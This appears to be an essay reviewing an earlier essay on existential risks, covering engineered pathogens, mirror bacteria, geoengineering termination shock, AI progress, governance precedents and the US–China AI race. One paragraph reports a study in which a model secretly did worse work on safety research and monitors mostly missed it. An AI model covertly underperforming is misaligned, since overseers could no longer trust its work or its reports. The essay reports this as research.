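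AI has made this question more urgent. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. Such viruses might one day treat infections. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. This precaution does not prove that the model was dangerous, but the essay's concern about access now applies to expertise as well as equipment.

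Mirror life is a newer concern. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like left and right hands, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has built one, and in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at doing so. In his 2025 review, Ó hÉigeartaigh reports their argument that mirror bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Such a bacterium comes closer than any example in the essay to the planet-changing organism on his list of possible existential catastrophes. Deciding where the halt should begin is harder, because mirror molecules cannot reproduce and might make useful drugs, but better ways of making them could also bring a mirror cell closer.

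### Geoengineering and termination shock

Ó hÉigeartaigh discusses stratospheric aerosol geoengineering, a proposal to imitate a large volcanic eruption. Aircraft or balloons would steadily release reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to reduce the sunlight reaching the ground. Supporters hope to prevent some of the worst damage from climate change while countries give up fossil fuels. He accepts that the idea has both appeal and problems. When he wrote, scientists had done few practical tests and did not know how the particles would affect rainfall and crops. They would also not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic.

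The main route to catastrophe is termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if the flights stopped. The particles would fall out of the air within a year or two, letting more sunlight through, while much of the carbon dioxide would remain for centuries. Suppose that greenhouse gases alone would warm the planet by 3 °C, and that the particles hold the warming at 1.5 °C. If the flights stopped, much of the other 1.5 °C would arrive within a decade or two, several times faster than today's warming. Wildlife and farmers would have far less time to adapt. The longer countries kept emitting while relying on the particles, the larger the shock would be.

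Parker and Irvine argue in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that people overestimate this risk. A few powerful countries could keep spare equipment and resume the flights before much warming occurred, and they would have strong reason to. But if a disaster stopped all of them, the rapid warming would hit a world already weakened by war or disease, the kind of combined crisis that Ó hÉigeartaigh fears most.

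Ó hÉigeartaigh asks whether one country should be allowed to use geoengineering alone, and how the world could decide together when some countries suffer more from warming and others are more afraid of geoengineering. He mentions a nuclear confrontation over it as a possible existential threat. Governments have made little progress on settling who may decide. In 2024 they failed to agree even on a resolution about geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly.

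Geoengineering trials remain small and unpopular. Harvard researchers abandoned a planned balloon experiment in 2024. Tennessee banned geoengineering that year and Florida followed in 2025, while Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research that includes small outdoor experiments. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports supporters' argument that without research, nobody will be able to make an informed decision later. Critics fear that research will weaken the will to cut emissions. Both could be right. Bans on small trials do not stop a determined government from deploying the technology without good evidence.

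### Has AI become the boldest wild card?

Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that AI may be the boldest wild card, because people owe everything they have achieved to intelligence. He expected it to find patterns in climate data and in millions of genomes, and worried about surveillance and cheap autonomous weapons. But he described the great majority of existing systems as narrow, lacking the general ability of humans, dogs or even rats to solve problems in the real world and apply experience to new situations.

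That comparison no longer works well. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) that the language model GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at physical tasks with a simulated robot. A rat may still be better at getting around an unfamiliar cellar, but these models are not narrow in his sense.

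Ó hÉigeartaigh was right that nobody knew how far off general AI was, and experts still disagree. He called the human brain the only proof that it was possible, and thought scientists would need decades to understand the brain well enough to reproduce its key functions. Developers have since built systems with broad abilities without that understanding, so progress in neuroscience was a poor guide to progress in AI.

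His boldest claim is that general AI could improve itself and quickly become superintelligent and impossible to control. He cites Stuart Russell's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each split nucleus splits more than one other on average. By the same logic, AI progress would accelerate only if each gain led to a larger one. If each gain led to another half as large, the total would level off at twice the first gain.

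The evidence so far doesn't show runaway self-improvement. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if AI's help is offsetting the growing difficulty of the work. The measured trend probably deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's remark in an interview.

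In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not been exposed to. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. This is a good reason to expect hospitals or courts to change slowly, but a weaker reason to rule out rapid progress inside an AI company, which can use an improvement at once.

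Control problems have also appeared in AI systems that are not superintelligent. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. This falls far short of an AI escaping control, but it makes the essay's worry less hypothetical.

### What Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in 2025

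In his 2025 review, Ó hÉigeartaigh asks only what could kill everyone and how likely it is. Many of his figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). For engineered pathogens he also cites Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who judge the risk to be much lower than Ord does.

| Cause | Likelihood of human extinction |
| --- | --- |
| All natural causes | Below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century |
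| Climate change | Very low as a direct cause |
| Natural pandemic | Very unlikely as the main cause |
| Engineered pathogen | "Extremely low" (Millett and Snyder-Beattie) to 1 in 30 in the coming century (Ord) |
| Nuclear war | Unlikely as a direct cause |
| AI that does not share human goals | 1 in 10 in the coming century (Ord) |

The figure for natural causes is based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The figures for new technologies are personal judgements, and Ó hÉigeartaigh says that Ord's overall estimate, a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century, involves some guesswork. He also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. The survey shows how common the worry is among AI researchers, but they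 have no record of similar events from which to estimate a probability.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's view has changed most clearly on nuclear war. In 2016 he thought nuclear winter might kill everyone, but in 2025 he considers direct extinction unlikely and expects that a nuclear war would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. He is also more cautious in his claims about climate change, partly because scientists have narrowed the range of warming they expect from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He now suggests that technologies not yet developed may plausibly be the greatest direct risk of extinction, whereas the essay treats them as a more speculative addition to its list.

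The essay's definition of an existential risk covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, so the review does not show that nuclear winter falls outside it. Even a war that killed 5 billion people would leave about 3 billion alive, and nobody knows whether they could rebuild.

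## What does the essay want done, and what has been done since?

Ó hÉigeartaigh wants researchers to look for dangerous technologies before they arrive, and scientists, governments and the public to steer them while they are still easy to change. Most of the cooperative efforts that encouraged him in 2016 have since proved weaker than he hoped. The clearest progress is in AI, where some governments have turned voluntary safety promises into law.

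### Looking ahead when experts disagree

Ó hÉigeartaigh begins by arguing that researchers should set aside ideas that are pure science fiction or many generations away, and study whatever could plausibly arrive within about fifty years. He admits that nobody could have predicted all the effects of the internet before 1960, or the development of nuclear weapons before 1945. But he thinks people could have worked out in general terms what a worldwide information network or an enormously powerful bomb might do.

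The history of nuclear physics suggests that ruling ideas out is the riskier step. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a novel of 1914. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who knew more about the atomic nucleus than almost anyone, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A panel of experts meeting that month could easily have struck atomic bombs off its list. It therefore matters a lot that Ó hÉigeartaigh wants to set unlikely ideas aside only for the time being.

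He also wants researchers to watch for two kinds of early sign. One is a threshold beyond which the world is likely to change, such as when solar power with storage becomes cheaper than fossil fuels. This is fairly easy to watch because prices are public. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that new solar plants in 2024 produced electricity about 41% more cheaply, on average, than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plants. Batteries add to the cost, so sunny countries are reaching his threshold first.

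The other sign, which is harder to spot, is a discovery that looks minor but brings a much bigger technology closer. In 2017, a few months after the essay appeared, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design they tested mainly on translation. Few people outside the field noticed it at the time, but it became the basis of modern language models.

Ó hÉigeartaigh wants better ways to get useful judgements from experts who disagree, because so much is uncertain. In a remark about the Doomsday Clock that CSER reproduced, he said of such risks that "there's not a huge amount of data to go on". One established method is the Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous reasons and then revise their answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed another, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.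 Neither fully solves the problem, since skill at test questions may not carry over to unprecedented events.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is probably the largest attempt to pool expert judgement on AI. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel. The panel gives technical feedback and does not endorse any policy, which presumably makes it easier for rival governments to take part.

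Ó hÉigeartaigh also expects false alarms and thinks researchers should be ready for them. In the simple case where a precaution costs *C* and would certainly prevent a disaster costing *L*, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above *C*/*L*. If the disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as the precaution, it makes sense to act on a warning with a 1 in 500 chance of being right, even though 499 out of 500 such warnings will be false.

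This works only if the precaution is fairly harmless. In Petrov's bunker, the response to a false alarm would have been the catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, call this danger "response risk". They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers controlled for the size and severity of the disaster. That is only a correlation, but it is a reason to answer weak warnings with extra monitoring or research and to be much more careful with emergency powers.

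### Can anyone steer a technology early enough?

Ó hÉigeartaigh turns to responsible innovation as a way to steer a technology. He cites *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), in which Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten ask innovators to anticipate effects, question their own assumptions, include the people affected and change course in response.

They had helped to apply these ideas to SPICE, a British geoengineering project that planned to pump water up a one-kilometre hose held by a balloon. The funders asked an independent panel to review the test before it could go ahead. The panel was satisfied that the test was safe but wanted more work on public opinion and on where the research might lead. The project's leaders cancelled the test in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application. Spraying a little water was harmless, so the review was useful mainly because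 it looked beyond the test itself. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh later discussed a paper on the cancellation, in which Currie argues that governance must account for how its own measures change scientists' incentives.

Ó hÉigeartaigh wants people to act early because a mature technology is hard to control. But early on, nobody knows what needs controlling. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). One of his examples is the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Governments could have changed how the technology developed more easily then, but they did not foresee smog or traffic jams. By the time they understood these harms, people had built cities around the car.

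Ó hÉigeartaigh proposes developing general principles and methods that work for many technologies, including ones nobody has thought of yet. This would save time, since a government that already has competent regulators and a system for reporting accidents doesn't have to build them in a crisis. But nobody can decide which experiment to forbid from general principles alone. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct if they turn out badly. That is sensible for cars, but less helpful when the first serious mistake might be irreversible.

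Conditional rules are a better answer, at least for AI. A developer can decide now what it will do if a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, without knowing whether any model ever will. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a World Internet Conference report that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led, recommends this approach for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would set thresholds, test for dangerous abilities before release, and keep the means to shut a system down or return to an earlier version. Such rules still depend on someone choosing the right tests, and on developers being willing to act on the results even when that is expensive.

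### How his hopeful precedents turned out

**Asilomar.** In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms. Researchers had already agreed to pause some of the work. The participants recommended stricter containment for riskier experiments and said scientists should not attempt the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the work proved safer than people had feared. This is close to what Collingridge wanted, because the rules were easy to loosen.

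The 1975 Asilomar conference is harder to copy now. The field was small then, and most of it relied on public money. The organisers also left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. In February 2025, about 300 people from a wider range of backgrounds met there for the fiftieth anniversary. They discussed AI in biology, dangerous pathogens and synthetic cells, and produced many separate recommendations instead of one set of rules.

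The first international summit on human gene editing, held in Washington in 2015, concluded that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Just before the second summit, in Hong Kong in 2018, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had created such babies. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The third summit, in London in 2023, still called the practice unacceptable. The summits gave scientists a shared standard for condemning He, but had no power to stop him.

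**Company ethics boards.** Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but never published a list of its members. In 2019 it announced a separate advisory council on AI, then dissolved it less than two weeks later after staff protested about one of its members. A board that a company can keep secret or abolish is unlikely to restrain it when the stakes are high, so company ethics boards are probably the weakest of Ó hÉigeartaigh's precedents.

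The Partnership on AI still exists and has grown well beyond its five founding companies. It helped launch a public database of AI incidents and has published guidance on synthetic media and on releasing large models safely. But its guidance is voluntary. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had seen no evidence that the partnership had changed its member companies' behaviour. Baidu, its first Chinese member, left the same year.

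Ó hÉigeartaigh admired the 2015 Paris climate agreement because countries promised to help future generations even where this might conflict with their own economic interests. But he reported that many experts thought its goals unrealistic. Each country sets its own target and is supposed to strengthen it every five years, but faces no penalty for missing it. The UN Environment Programme counted only 60 parties with new targets for 2035 by the end of September 2025, months after the deadline. The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

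Nearly every other country has stayed in the Paris Agreement, which is decent evidence that countries will keep cooperating when one large member leaves. It is much weaker evidence that they will make sacrifices for people not yet born.

### What AI developers must do now

Governments started with voluntary promises on AI too. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credit the summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 with the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI and with commitments from leading companies to adopt safety frameworks. These are documents in which a company explains how it will assess and limit severe risks. Such frameworks are now a legal duty in some places:

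| Measure | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours; fines reach $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
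| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure | Duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers a year later |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Voluntary; announced in November 2026 |

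The details of the New York law come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

The binding rules are an advance on 2016, when Ó hÉigeartaigh could point only to conferences and advisory groups. But the two American laws mostly require companies to publish and follow their own plans, so a weak plan can still be legal. California and the EU use the amount of computing power used in training to help decide which models their rules cover. This is easy to measure, but it can miss a capable model trained with less computing power. The World Internet Conference report instead defines frontier AI by its abilities, which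 are more closely related to the danger but harder to turn into a clear legal test.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh and the AI race

None of these laws applies worldwide, and much of Ó hÉigeartaigh's recent work is about cooperation between countries that distrust each other. According to CSaP, he leads several projects with researchers in China and elsewhere, and co-chairs the governance programme of the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

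He and Zeng Yi, who works on AI safety in Beijing, have co-led two reports for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with close ties to the Chinese government. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide system centred on the United Nations. The 2026 report assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This is worrying for anyone who shares the essay's interest in close calls, because people can't learn from incidents that go unreported.

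The reports bring together Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent with researchers from Europe and elsewhere. That is an achievement, but cooperation on these terms has limits. The 2025 report criticises export controls in language close to the Chinese government's, and the 2026 report leaves out military AI, where distrust between governments is probably greatest.

He has worried about the language of an AI race for longer. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that both a real race and mere talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely. If each side believes the other will press ahead whatever happens, neither gains much by slowing down, so the belief can start a race even if it is false.

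In 2025 he went further and argued that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is largely untrue. The 2026 paper *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In an article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that the main aim of Chinese policy is to spread AI through the economy. They see no sign of a huge state project to build general AI, and say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt such AI is imminent.

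*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by Yi-Ling Liu in Transformer, draws on a paper Liu wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. It describes how American companies have used the story of an AI race. In 2024, for example, opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. Liu accepts that some people who tell this story sincerely believe it.

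The evidence better supports the narrower claim that Chinese plans seem to treat AI mostly as an economic tool and that American companies plainly benefit from fear of China. But Liu reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba want to build general AI, and that China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it. A government can also change its priorities or keep a project secret. The two countries compete over chips and military technology whether or not either is aiming for superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that rivalry will continue, and want to keep it within safe bounds.

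### Who gets to decide?

Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that decisions with long-term consequences for everyone must not rest with a small group or reflect only its values. He would involve scientists, companies, regulators, campaigners and the people a technology affects. But he doesn't explain how billions of people could take part, or who would decide if they disagreed.

Cremer and Kemp think the field itself falls short of this standard. They argue that its dominant school combines three unusual beliefs: that morality means maximising total well-being, that humans should become something more advanced, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes the first belief. The main research centres are in a few rich places, including Oxford and Cambridge, and depend heavily on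 wealthy donors.

They also accuse the school of treating technology as almost unstoppable, so that its members rarely consider banning a technology. They offer weather modification as a counterexample. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed research into such methods.

Some of this applies to the essay. Ó hÉigeartaigh uses the school's definition of existential risk, hopes that humanity will reach the stars, and writes much more about steering technologies than about stopping them. But he doesn't use enormous numbers of future people to justify sacrifices today. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct.

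In 2018, before Cremer and Kemp published their criticism, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh called for diverse voices at every stage of a technology's development. They pointed to a new group in the British parliament that spoke up for future generations. Such groups can raise issues but can't make law.

Citizens' assemblies come closer to the missing mechanism. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly used a lottery to choose 100 people from around the world to discuss the climate crisis. Their conclusions were not binding and they were a tiny sample of humanity, but they were at least not a self-selected group of experts. An assembly of living people could still neglect future generations, so it would complement the parliamentary approach, not replace it.

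### Would one safe century be enough?

Ó hÉigeartaigh ends the essay by hoping that if humanity does well this century, it will have a long future on Earth and among the stars. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges arguments of this kind, pointing out that surviving one dangerous century is worth much less if the next is just as dangerous.

In the simplest version of his model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity is certain to survive this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of getting that future by *r*. The gain is therefore *r* × *v*/*r* = *v*, the value of a single century, however large the risk is. A higher risk makes protection more useful now, but humanity will then probably not last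 long afterwards.

The result changes if the risk falls after this century. The table assumes a 1 in 6 risk this century and a constant lower risk from then on:

| Risk in each later century | Value of removing this century's risk |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 6 | 1 century |
| 1 in 100 | About 17 centuries |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1,667 centuries |

So Ó hÉigeartaigh's hope depends on later centuries being far safer than this one. He suggests that better technology might deflect asteroids and control pandemics, and that a civilisation spread across several worlds would be harder to destroy. But settlements in space would offer little protection against an AI that could follow people there, and new inventions may bring new dangers.

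A second reply is that good institutions might reduce the risk in every century, not just this one. If they halved a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, the expected future would grow from 5 centuries to 11. That is a large benefit, but far smaller than the astronomical values that some longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have in mind.

The most convincing reply is that people alive today, and their children, have reason enough to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, even if later generations will face dangers of their own. By Thorstad's result, removing this century's risk is still worth a whole century of human life, which is enormous by any ordinary standard.
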